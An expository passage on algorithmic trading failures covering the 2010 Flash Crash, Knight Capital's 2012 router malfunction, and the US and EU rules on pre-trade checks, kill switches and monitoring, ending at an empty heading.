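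The researchers looked for intermediaries, accounts that buy and sell all day without building up a large position. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash and kept its holdings very small compared with its trading volume. They classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, as Market Makers. Each account kept its class on 6 May regardless of how it traded that day, so the researchers could see whether its behaviour had changed.

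No intermediary in the E-mini had a duty to keep buying. On all four days, the High Frequency Traders' combined holdings stayed below about 4,000 contracts and the Market Makers' below 1,500. The fund company was selling 75,000, so even if every intermediary had stayed in the market, they would have held only a small part of that amount.

The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price. The Market Makers' pattern on 6 May differed from that of the previous three days, but the High Frequency Traders' pattern did not change detectably while the price was falling. The High Frequency Traders normally reacted slightly ahead of everyone else. Before the crash, they did about 34 percent of the buying that took existing offers, but 58 percent of it in the last 100 contracts before the best offer rose. On 6 May they sold about 2,000 contracts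 shortly before CME's pause, while the Market Makers held their contracts until after it.

A supervisor's alarm for unusual behaviour might have missed the fastest programs, because they were doing what they did every day. But the fall lasted only about 13 minutes, so the test could have missed a moderate change in their behaviour, and the data leave out orders that never led to a trade.

Kirilenko and colleagues also became more cautious about blaming fast traders. In an early version of their paper, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility". In the May 2014 version, they still said that fast traders had contributed to the crash. In the published abstract, they say only that the traders' trading pattern did not change. The milder wording fits the method better, since the comparison shows how holdings and prices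 moved together, not which caused the other.

### Objections to the official account

The day after the report came out, CME Group defended the fund company, saying the company had accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and had sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The staff's figures support the second point. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, or about 6,700 a minute, while prices were recovering. So the pace of the sale alone cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

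The 5 percent figure is less persuasive. The algorithm targeted a share of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume dropped whenever trading sped up. Much of that volume also came from fast traders who bought contracts and resold them almost immediately. A better comparison is with traders who were building up or reducing positions over a longer period. Between 2:32 and 2:45, those reducing positions sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, of which the algorithm sold 35,000, or 44 percent. Those building up positions bought only about 50,000. Without the algorithm, if everyone else had acted the same way, these traders' purchases would have slightly exceeded their sales. That is a big assumption, but the comparison makes it hard to dismiss the algorithm's sale as a minor factor.

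The data firm Nanex objected that the company had only placed offers and waited for buyers, and so had not pushed the price down by selling into existing bids. Menkveld and Yueshen largely answered this objection when they studied the company's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

Menkveld and Yueshen suggest instead, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy from a large seller in one market and quickly resell in others, which connects the seller to buyers in those markets. If they stop, the seller reaches only the buyers in its own market (Menkveld, 2017). According to an INSEAD Knowledge article about the study, prices on different venues had drifted apart just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were also the first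 to crash.

The order of events supports them, but they rightly call their evidence "suggestive", because whatever frightened buyers away could also have made prices diverge. Arbitrage had not stopped completely either. Trading firms told the SEC and CFTC staff that they were buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares during the worst minutes, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that accounts which may have been doing this absorbed most of the excess selling. Both explanations could be partly right, since arbitrageurs may have carried the selling into the stock market until they could not or would not take on any more.

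Slow data may have added to the confusion. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or more, according to ForexLive (2010). The staff did not think the delays were the main cause, but the delays would have made it harder for a risk manager to tell whether a price was real. The US government later said that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had also contributed to the crash, but a study of the complete order book, summarised in beSpacific's *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, finds this highly unlikely.

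### What people decided

The most important human decision came before 2:32. According to Financial Planning, the trader used a pull-down menu to choose an algorithm based only on volume. It also quotes Kirilenko, then a CFTC economist, calling this "an unfortunate selection when markets were already under stress". Barclays had supplied the algorithm, but Waddell & Reed set its parameters. Within the previous year, Waddell & Reed had made a sale at least as large more slowly, by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours.

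A minimum price would have stopped the algorithm during the fall. It would also have left Waddell & Reed only partly protected if the market had kept falling, so omitting it was not an obvious mistake. The company said it sold because it feared the European crisis would spread to the United States, and CME considered the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice.

Someone could have stopped the algorithm during the roughly 19 minutes it was selling. That was ample time to notice the falling price, but the staff's summary mentions no attempt to intervene. During the same minutes, people at other firms were deciding whether to restart systems that had paused automatically. The company's algorithm had no automatic pause, so it would keep selling unless someone stopped it.

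After the market closed, officials at the exchanges and FINRA chose the 60 percent threshold for cancelling trades. In the following months, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual stocks and clearer cancellation rules. In 2011, an advisory committee to the SEC and the CFTC recommended requiring trading firms to show that they had considered how an algorithm would behave in very volatile markets, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

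The Waddell & Reed algorithm could easily have passed a simple version of such a test. Firms often test algorithms on records of past trading, where the volume is fixed. The algorithm's own sales would not have raised that volume, so the feedback loop that made it sell faster on 6 May would not have appeared.

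## Knight Capital's 45 minutes on 1 August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders to US markets for about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out why. Knight bought and sold billions of dollars of stock that nobody had asked for, whereas Waddell & Reed's algorithm two years earlier had sold contracts the company wanted to sell, but too fast. Knight lost more than $460 million, and within a week it had sold most of itself to a group of investors to stay in business.

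Knight, based in Jersey City, employed about 1,400 people and handled roughly a tenth of all US stock trading, much of it for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade. Until about 2005, its market makers combined manual and automated trading. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, then automated the whole business despite resistance inside the firm, as he told Flanagan (2014) in *Lifetime Achievement*.

The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them, but they are detailed and mostly match what journalists heard at the time.

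### How 212 orders became four million trades

On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was starting a program to attract small investors' orders by offering them better prices. To take part, Knight had to change the code in SMARS, its order router. SMARS received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues.

The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers, where an order could still activate it. The programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that came with an order. A "yes" switched on Power Peg in the old code but switched on the functions for the exchange's new program in the new code. Reusing the flag was safe only if no server still had the old code.

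From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician failed to copy it to one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. As a result, the same flag had a different effect on that server than on the other seven.

A 2005 code change made this slip far more expensive. When Knight was still using Power Peg, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. Knight then moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code without retesting Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent was complete.

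Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 at a time. With a working counter, the router stops after ten orders. Without one, it keeps sending them, and each order looks normal. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

The faulty code processed 212 customer orders that morning and produced over 4 million executions, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares per customer order, and almost 1,500 executions a second. Executions averaged only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of single orders would probably have caught very little.

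Knight had a price check in SMARS that stopped an order from trading more than 9.5 percent beyond the best quote at the time the parent order arrived. The check did not cover orders received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 parent orders.

By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion short in another 74. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14.

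### Ninety-seven e-mails

Knight had a chance to find the fault before it lost any money. Some customers had sent orders for trading before the 9:30 open, and SMARS processed those too. Between about 8:01 and the open, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them then or used them later to diagnose the problem.

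The message is startling in hindsight because it referred to Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, and it arrived on the first morning of the code meant to replace that function. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and the people who received them generally did not read them. A reader would also have needed to know what Power Peg was. Someone who knew would have had almost an hour and a half to compare the eight servers or postpone Knight's part in the new program.

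### What the staff could see

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held several kinds of trade, including those that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Because the account mixed these trades, it was hard for them to tell quickly where the new positions were coming from.

Knight's staff were looking at PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk, which displayed positions after the trades had taken place. It raised no automatic alerts and didn't display limits, so staff had to know already that the 33 Account was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. PMON also lagged when trading was heavy, which made some of its reports inaccurate that morning.

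People outside the firm could see that something was wrong too. Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open, according to *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced. Some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers, the same article reports. Many people on the exchange floor knew the strange trades came from Knight, the Daily Maverick reported. Exchange staff slowed trading in individual stocks by hand, and automatic pauses halted trading in at least six, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight market making unit had technical issue in early swings*.

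According to a Wall Street Journal report, the exchange's call came at about 9:35. The Journal's unnamed sources, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), said Knight's traders and supervisors then struggled to find which part of their systems was at fault.

### Removing the wrong code

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this. It relied mainly on its technology staff, who searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading. They looked through eight sets of software before they found it, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

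At one point Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a reasonable guess, because the trouble had started on the new code's first day and going back to the last version that worked is an ordinary remedy. But the old version contained Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so all eight servers now had the fault. If Knight's systems shared the orders evenly among the servers, eight times as many new orders would have reached the faulty code as before.

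The SEC does not give a time for this step. An analysis of trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange, cited by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, may help to date it. In the first minute, volume was 12 percent above the average of the previous seven days. By the third minute it was 116 percent above, and at 9:58 it peaked at about six times the average, before falling to nearly normal by 10:15. A fault that spread from one server to eight would fit this pattern, but so would a single faulty server, because each new parent order started another stream of child orders that did not stop.

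It isn't entirely clear who stopped the orders. The SEC describes Knight as having stopped sending them, while the Journal's sources said the exchange called several times "before deciding to shut the firm off". Both could be true if the exchange blocked Knight's orders while Knight was shutting down its own systems. If the exchange acted first, Knight's staff had not managed to stop the program despite the calls.

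Joyce was at home that morning, recovering from knee surgery. A colleague phoned him with the news, and his wife drove him to the office. His account to Flanagan does not mention anyone waiting for his permission to disconnect.

### Paying for the positions

The exchange reviewed 140 securities and cancelled trades in only six, where the price was at least 30 percent away from its level at the start of trading. Knight's trades in the other 134 stood. For Wizzard Software, the exchange cancelled trades at or above $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. That cutoff implies a starting price of $3.60. A purchase at $4.60, 28 percent above that price, would have stood.

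Knight asked the SEC to release it from more of the trades, and the SEC refused. The Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that Joyce said on television that he respected the decision but that "by any definition this was an error". But whether a trade was cancelled depended on its price, not on the trader's intent. Many of the people on the other side had traded in good faith and may already have made other decisions based on those trades.

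Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount. On 2 August Knight announced a loss of $440 million, well above its $289 million revenue for the whole second quarter (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). Knight later raised the figure to $461.1 million. Its shares closed at $10.33 on 31 July and at $2.58 on 2 August.

Several large brokers stopped sending orders to Knight, which made its shortage of money worse. Over the weekend, Joyce negotiated with possible rescuers while lawyers prepared a bankruptcy filing in case the talks failed, according to *Knight Capital Skirts Collapse as Investors Offer Lifeline* (2012). On Monday 6 August, six firms led by the investment bank Jefferies paid $400 million for preferred stock that they could convert into about 73 percent of the company. Knight conceded in a filing, reproduced in Mondo Visione's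 *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), that there had been "substantial doubt" about whether it could continue.

The price worked out at $1.50 a share. A company selling such a large stake would normally need shareholder approval, but the exchange waived the vote because Knight might not have survived the wait. Some customers stayed away even after the rescue. August volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, was 44 percent lower than in July, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012). Getco, a high-speed trading firm that had joined the rescue, merged with Knight in July 2013, and Joyce resigned two days after the merger closed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

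### A limit that would have taken about a second

The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, counting long and short positions together. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so it worked only if a person noticed the breach and acted.

The long and short positions totaled about $6.65 billion, or almost $2.5 million a second if spread evenly over the 45 minutes. At that rate, if Knight's computers had enforced the limit automatically, it would have taken effect after about eight tenths of a second.

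Knight's final loss was about 6.9 percent of its $6.65 billion in positions. Applying the same percentage to smaller positions gives a rough idea of how much stopping earlier would have saved.

| Time from the open to the stop | Total positions | Loss at 6.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
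| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The table assumes an even rate of trading, which is certainly not exactly right. The volume figures suggest that the faulty trading began slowly and sped up, so the positions after one minute and after five minutes were probably smaller than the table shows. If the program began at a fortieth of its average pace, it would have taken about half a minute to reach $2 million. The calculation also assumes that nearly all the unwanted positions went through the 33 Account.

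The 6.9 percent also measures more than the program's bad trades, because it includes price moves after the trading stopped and the discount that Goldman Sachs received for taking the shares. A firm with only $2 million of shares to sell could have done so within minutes at a much smaller cost. Both problems make the estimates for an early stop too high, so they strengthen the case for the limit.

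Knight handled a tenth of US stock trading and might well have had $2 million of unmatched trades on an ordinary busy morning, so a computer that cut off its router whenever it reached the actual $2 million limit would have been a nuisance. Knight could have avoided this by setting a higher limit for the automatic cutoff. At $100 million, the cutoff would have come after 41 seconds at the average rate, with a loss of around $7 million.

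An automatic limit would also need to count orders that had been sent but not yet filled, because those could still add to the position after the cutoff. Knight's existing position limits did not count them. The firm did know how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut themselves down when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

### Why it took so long to stop

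The computers' speed explains why no one stopped them in the first few seconds, but not why they ran for 45 minutes. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* gives the common explanation that the computers worked so fast that there was little time to stop them once they had started. But if Knight lost money at an even rate, a person who took a full minute to notice the trouble and cut the connection would have cost the firm about $10 million, or 2 percent of the final loss. David Lauer, who had recently worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if the trouble had lasted even a minute or two, and that half an hour was "shocking".

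If the Journal's sources were right, the exchange had called Knight by 9:35. About 89 percent of the loss was still to come, assuming it built up at an even rate, and probably more, since the trading was speeding up. Most of the loss therefore came after people at Knight had reason to think something was badly wrong.

Poor information is a more plausible explanation. To repair SMARS, the staff had to discover the reused flag, the server that the technician had missed and the counter that someone had moved seven years earlier, which no one could have been expected to do in five minutes. But stopping the trading only required them to know that Knight was sending orders it should not have been sending.

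Even so, they may not have known which system to disconnect. Cutting off everything would have abandoned customers throughout the market, perhaps because of a fault in one small program. SMARS handled only about one percent of US stock trading, so disconnecting it alone would have been much easier to justify. But PMON and the 33 Account made it hard to identify the router as the source, or to see how much money each minute of delay cost. A manager who knew the firm was losing about $10 million a minute would surely have accepted an hour without customers' orders.

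There is less evidence about who had the authority to disconnect the system. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but this doesn't show that a manager refused a request to do so or that nobody in the room had the power. The people handling the emergency normally found and fixed faults, and they treated it as a repair. Without an instruction to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards, it can always seem worth searching for another minute, because they might be about to find it.

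The missing instruction probably explains more of the loss than anything else that happened after the open. Better displays would have helped, but the exchange's calls gave Knight enough reason to stop, and with a clear rule the staff would have known what to do while they were still confused. An automatic limit would have worked even if the staff had been slow, badly informed and unsure who was in charge.

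### How the reviews missed it

The SEC's market access rule, which took effect in July 2011, required brokers such as Knight to have controls that block mistaken orders and keep the firm within preset financial limits. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before that date and concluded that they satisfied the rule.

The reviewers mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before the router, so a customer's order could pass them all and then multiply inside SMARS. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

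Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still using that data to produce real quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the controls on that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for fixing only that exact problem without asking whether its other systems could also flood the market with mistaken orders.

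The rule also required the chief executive to certify the controls every year. In March 2012 Joyce signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, when it should have stated that Knight's controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar error, and all of them believed Knight was following the rule. Correct wording would have made no practical difference, because the signatures were based on reviews that had never examined the router.

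According to the SEC, a second technician checking the installation, or a procedure that made the automatic e-mails part of Knight's monitoring, could have prevented the episode. A requirement to retest Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that its counter no longer worked. Missing checks like these are easier to identify in hindsight, and Knight could not have foreseen every way old code might fail. But comparing the router's output with its input would have caught the extra orders whatever their cause.

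In October 2013 Knight's successor company agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, less than 3 percent of what the error had cost. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The company also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including whether its computers automatically checked firm-wide financial limits before sending each order.

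## Limits checked before every order, and kill switches

The SEC's market access rule requires a broker's computers to check every order before sending it to a market. Knight Capital broke the rule just over a year after it took effect. An EU standard on algorithmic trading requires similar checks and also covers testing, monitoring and kill switches, which cancel a system's outstanding orders and block new ones. Together, the two laws describe most of what replaced the person who once looked at each order.

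The SEC wrote its rule largely to end "naked" access, in which some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, with no check on the way. The broker was legally responsible for those orders but could be unaware of them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, calculates what a faulty program could do with such access. At 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, a two-minute delay in noticing the fault would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

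Customers liked direct access partly because sending orders through the broker's systems took longer. A broker that required checks risked losing those customers to one that didn't, and similar pressure had made human review impractical. The SEC removed this competitive pressure by requiring every broker to run the checks. This didn't have to slow the market to human speed, because a computer can compare an order with a limit almost instantly.

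### What the two laws require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm and to firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market. The UK kept it after leaving the EU.

| | SEC market access rule | EU standard |
|---|---|---|
| What must be automatic | Rejecting orders that exceed a credit or capital limit, look mistaken, or break a rule that applies before entry | Rejecting orders outside price, size, value and message limits; switching off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
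| What people monitor | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades | The trader in charge and an independent risk function watch all algorithmic trading in real time |
| Who can stop trading | The broker's own staff, who alone control the limits | Staff with access to the kill switch |
| Who vouches for the controls | The chief executive, every year | The risk function reports every year, internal audit checks the report, and senior management approves it |

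The SEC rule covers orders that people type in as well as orders from programs, while the EU standard covers only algorithmic trading. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), counts trading as algorithmic even when a trader authorises each order before it goes out, because a computer has still decided the price, size or timing. So a firm whose traders review every order still needs the automatic limits. The briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026), but it encourages national regulators to use it in their inspections.

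### Checks on a single order

A price collar rejects orders that are too far from the market price. With a stock at $40 and a collar of 5 percent, it rejects buy orders above $42 and sell orders below $38. But a collar that follows the latest price moves down as the stock falls. A program that pushes the stock down 1 percent at a time can take it to about $32.70 in twenty steps without any single order coming near the limit. The European Commission requires collars to work over a set period as well as order by order, which can catch a slide like this.

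Size caps can limit the number of shares in an order or its total value, and the EU standard requires both. A cap of 10,000 shares alone would allow a $20,000 order in a $2 stock and a $30 million order in a $3,000 stock. Neither kind of cap would catch a typing error that the SEC uses as an example, in which someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. That order is for fewer shares and is still worth $4,000, so only a price check would catch the mistake.

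A duplicate check looks for an order that repeats a recent one. Mistaken repeats are hard to identify because an execution algorithm may send hundreds of nearly identical child orders on purpose. Firms told the SEC that they might reject valid orders. The SEC kept the requirement but let brokers set the check according to the type of customer and how that customer normally trades.

Message limits cap how many instructions a firm can send to an exchange in a given time. In the EU standard, they cover cancellations as well as new and changed orders. A malfunctioning program may already have reached the limit when the firm needs to cancel thousands of its orders, so emergency cancellations must be able to bypass the firm's own cap.

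### A loop made of acceptable orders

A program can do a lot of damage with orders that each pass these checks. For example, a broker's algorithm might have to buy 20,000 shares at about $50 for a customer, a parent order worth $1 million. It sends child orders for about 200 shares, worth about $10,000 each, so about 100 of them should fill the parent order. But because of a fault, the algorithm keeps no record of what it has sent, so it continues past that point at 50 orders a second.

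The broker allows up to 5,000 shares and $250,000 per order, prices within 3 percent of the market, and 100 messages a second. Every order is within these limits, and the duplicate check flags none of them because the algorithm varies their sizes slightly to make the orders harder for other traders to recognise.

The broker also has a $5 million exposure limit for this customer, which caps the total value of stock the customer could end up buying. In the table, each order waits eight seconds in the order book before it trades.

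| Seconds from the start | Orders sent | Already bought | Still waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 8 | 400 | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 10 | 500 | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| 18 | 900 | $5 million | $4 million | $9 million |

If the limit counts orders as soon as the algorithm sends them, it blocks the algorithm after 10 seconds, and the customer can't end up with more than $5 million of stock. If it counts only completed trades, it blocks the algorithm after 18 seconds, with another $4 million of bids still in the order book. Unless someone cancels those bids in time, the customer owns $9 million of stock.

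The gap widens when nobody is selling. After a minute without a trade, the algorithm would have $30 million of bids in the market, but a limit based on completed trades would show no exposure. A single large seller, quite possibly reacting to bad news about the company, could then fill every bid at once.

One commenter on the draft rule asked the SEC to count only completed trades. The SEC refused, but to accommodate traders who cancel most of their orders, it lets brokers discount outstanding orders according to how likely they are to trade. If a market maker has $50 million of bids in the market and 2 percent of them normally trade, the broker could count them as $1 million.

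This method can fail because the percentage can change quickly. In a sudden fall, sellers take far more of the waiting bids, and if 20 percent of those bids trade, the market maker has bought $10 million of stock. The SEC tells brokers to keep checking the accuracy of their models, but a model that is right almost every day may still fail when the limit matters most. The EU standard requires firms to count all orders toward their limits as soon as they send them.

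In this example, even the stricter exposure limit stops the algorithm only after it has ordered five times what the customer wanted. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply size and value limits to the parent order as well as to child orders, and to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order. That comparison, which Knight's router lacked, would have stopped the loop after 100 orders, or two seconds.

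### At the broker or at the exchange

Some commenters wanted exchanges to run the checks, because an exchange can treat every order it receives the same way. The SEC left the duty with brokers, though it lets them use checks that an exchange provides.

A check at an exchange covers only the orders sent there, but a broker can divide a customer's overall limit among exchanges. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. The broker can't raise the limit at one exchange to reflect unused limits at the others, so a customer who trades on only one is blocked with 80 percent of the overall limit unused. A central check at the broker lets the customer use the full limit on any exchange, and the broker also knows more about the customer's finances than an exchange does.

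The exchange's advantage is that its checks keep working when a firm's own systems have failed. The SEC noted that exchanges could add their own checks to the brokers' checks, and for a large firm the extra layer seems well worth having.

Both laws restrict who may change the limits. Under the SEC rule, a broker can buy its risk software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. Otherwise, the SEC argued, the customer would be "policing itself". The rule does let a broker pass some tasks to another registered broker with a closer relationship to the final customer. The EU standard also gives sole power over the limits to the firm that provides market access, and that firm must run its own checks even if the client already has some.

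### What a kill switch leaves undone

The European Commission requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. The firm must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, trading desk or client, so that it can cancel only a faulty program's orders. Such tracing would have helped Knight's staff, who couldn't tell which system was at fault. The SEC rule doesn't separately require a kill switch. Its limits block new orders but don't withdraw those already in the market.

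A kill switch can't undo completed trades, and some orders will trade before the cancellation reaches the exchange. In the loop example, using the kill switch after 10 seconds cancels $4 million of bids and leaves the customer with the $1 million of stock they wanted. Using it after 18 seconds leaves them with $5 million of stock. Someone then has to decide whether to sell the extra $4 million at once or gradually, and the switch may have disabled the system that would normally sell it. The EU standard requires firms to have another way of managing their orders and positions after a shutdown.

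A kill switch can also leave a hedge half finished. Suppose a market maker's program buys $5 million of shares in an index fund and is about to sell $5 million of index futures to offset almost all of any loss if the market falls. If someone uses the kill switch between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without the hedge. A 2 percent fall before it can sell the futures another way costs it $100,000. A firm that runs thousands of such pairs could be left with a large unintended bet.

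Cancelling a firm's orders also affects other traders, because those orders were part of the market's liquidity. The EU standard requires that a firm can shut down its algorithms without creating disorderly trading conditions. This requirement is hard to reconcile with cancelling everything immediately if the firm supplies a large share of the bids in a stock. The standard leaves firms to resolve this conflict in their own kill-switch policies.

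### Stopping automatically or waiting for a person

The EU standard relies on automatic stops for some faults and on people for others. Firms must count how many times a strategy executes, and after a preset number of repeat executions the system switches itself off. Only a designated member of staff can turn it back on.

No single number is enough to detect every kind of trouble, so people also have to monitor each algorithm in real time. The trader in charge of it does this, and so does a risk function that doesn't report to that trader. ESMA says that the head of the trading desk is not independent enough to fill the risk role, and that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader. The monitoring staff respond to alerts, including alerts that one of their algorithms has triggered a trading halt at an exchange.

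Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The faulty program in the SEC's example sends $6 million of orders a second, so it could send $30 million before the alert appeared. If a person took another minute to understand the alert and act, the program would send $360 million more. Monitoring staff therefore can't be the main protection against a program that sends faulty orders this quickly. They are more useful when trouble builds over minutes, such as when an algorithm is working as designed in a market that has run short of buyers.

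Automatic stops can halt a program that is working properly, and a sharp fall in prices can trigger many firms' stops at once, as in May 2010. A person can sometimes tell that an unusual total has an innocent explanation, or shut down one algorithm and keep the hedges running. But when a program can lose money much faster than a person can work out why, it makes sense for the computer to stop trading first and for a person to decide whether to restart.

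The European Commission requires firms to ensure exchanges and regulators can reach their monitoring staff at any time, and to test the contact arrangements periodically. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

### The people who answer for the controls

Under the SEC rule, a broker must review its controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* guidance describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certificate, and Knight's failure showed that the certificate is unreliable when the testing is inadequate.

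The EU standard spreads responsibility more widely and starts earlier. Before a firm launches or substantially updates an algorithm, someone chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must test it away from the live market, then set limits on how many securities and venues it may trade, how large its positions may grow, and the price, value and number of its orders. For every material software change, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. This record gives someone a reason to ask whether a technician installed the change on every server, though it doesn't prove that one did.

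Firms must also stress-test their systems every year with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. This may not be enough. If a firm's busiest day in a calm half-year was three times its average, the test covers six times the average, but trading volume rose almost tenfold at some firms during the crash of May 2010. The test also checks only capacity, so a system could pass it and still make terrible trades.

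In the United States, some of the people who design the programs are personally answerable too. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* required more people to register as securities traders from January 2017. According to the SEC order approving the change, it covers those "primarily responsible for the design, development or significant modification" of algorithmic trading strategies, and those who supervise this work day to day. They have to pass the Series 57 examination, as the National Law Review's *FINRA Releases Notice Regarding SEC's Approval Algorithmic Trading Developer* reports.

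Requiring designers to register treats writing a trading program as a form of trading. That seems right, because the designer makes many of the decisions that traders used to make at the moment of the trade. An examination can test whether designers know the rules, but it can't show that a particular program is safe. A programmer who writes one part of a strategy under someone else's direction may not have to register, even though Knight's disaster began with routine work of that kind.

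### The futures rule that never took effect

The CFTC proposed a comparable rule for US futures markets, Regulation Automated Trading, in December 2015 and revised it in November 2016, according to its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Firms that traded their own money by algorithm would have had to register with the CFTC and adopt pre-trade controls, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). The proposals would also have required firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew all of the proposals after strong opposition from the industry.

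Supporters of access to source code argue that order records show what a program did, but not what its designers intended or how it would behave in other conditions. With the code, investigators could look for instructions to spoof, which means placing orders the firm intends to cancel. They could also start investigating a disruption immediately.

However, the code may be a trading firm's most valuable secret, and each extra copy or reader makes a leak more likely. A subpoena, a formal demand that the firm can contest in court, gives some protection against careless or overly broad requests. Code can also mislead without the settings and data the program used.

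The failures of 2010 and 2012 give the proposal only modest support. Waddell & Reed's algorithm did what its designers intended, and Knight's new code worked properly on the servers that had it. Inspectors would have learned more by asking what would stop the router if it sent too many orders. Access to code would probably help most in cases of suspected manipulation, where the CFTC can still subpoena it.

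On 25 June 2020 the CFTC commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT and 4–1 to propose a set of principles instead, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, says the new proposal drew on extensive discussions with its members. The final version, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), applies to exchanges. The first principle requires an exchange to have rules for its users that prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. As proposed, the other two required an exchange to run pre-trade controls on all electronic orders and to tell the CFTC promptly about any significant disruption, according to Mondaq's summary.

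The proposal prescribed no particular controls and did not make an exchange automatically liable if a disruption happened anyway, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented and asked whether the principles differed materially from the status quo, according to Mayer Brown's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020). His question was fair, since exchanges such as CME had run their own safeguards for years. Flexible principles adapt better to new technology than a fixed list of checks, but they give an inspector less to test and rely on exchanges, which can't add up a firm's activity in other markets.

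### How firms apply the limits now

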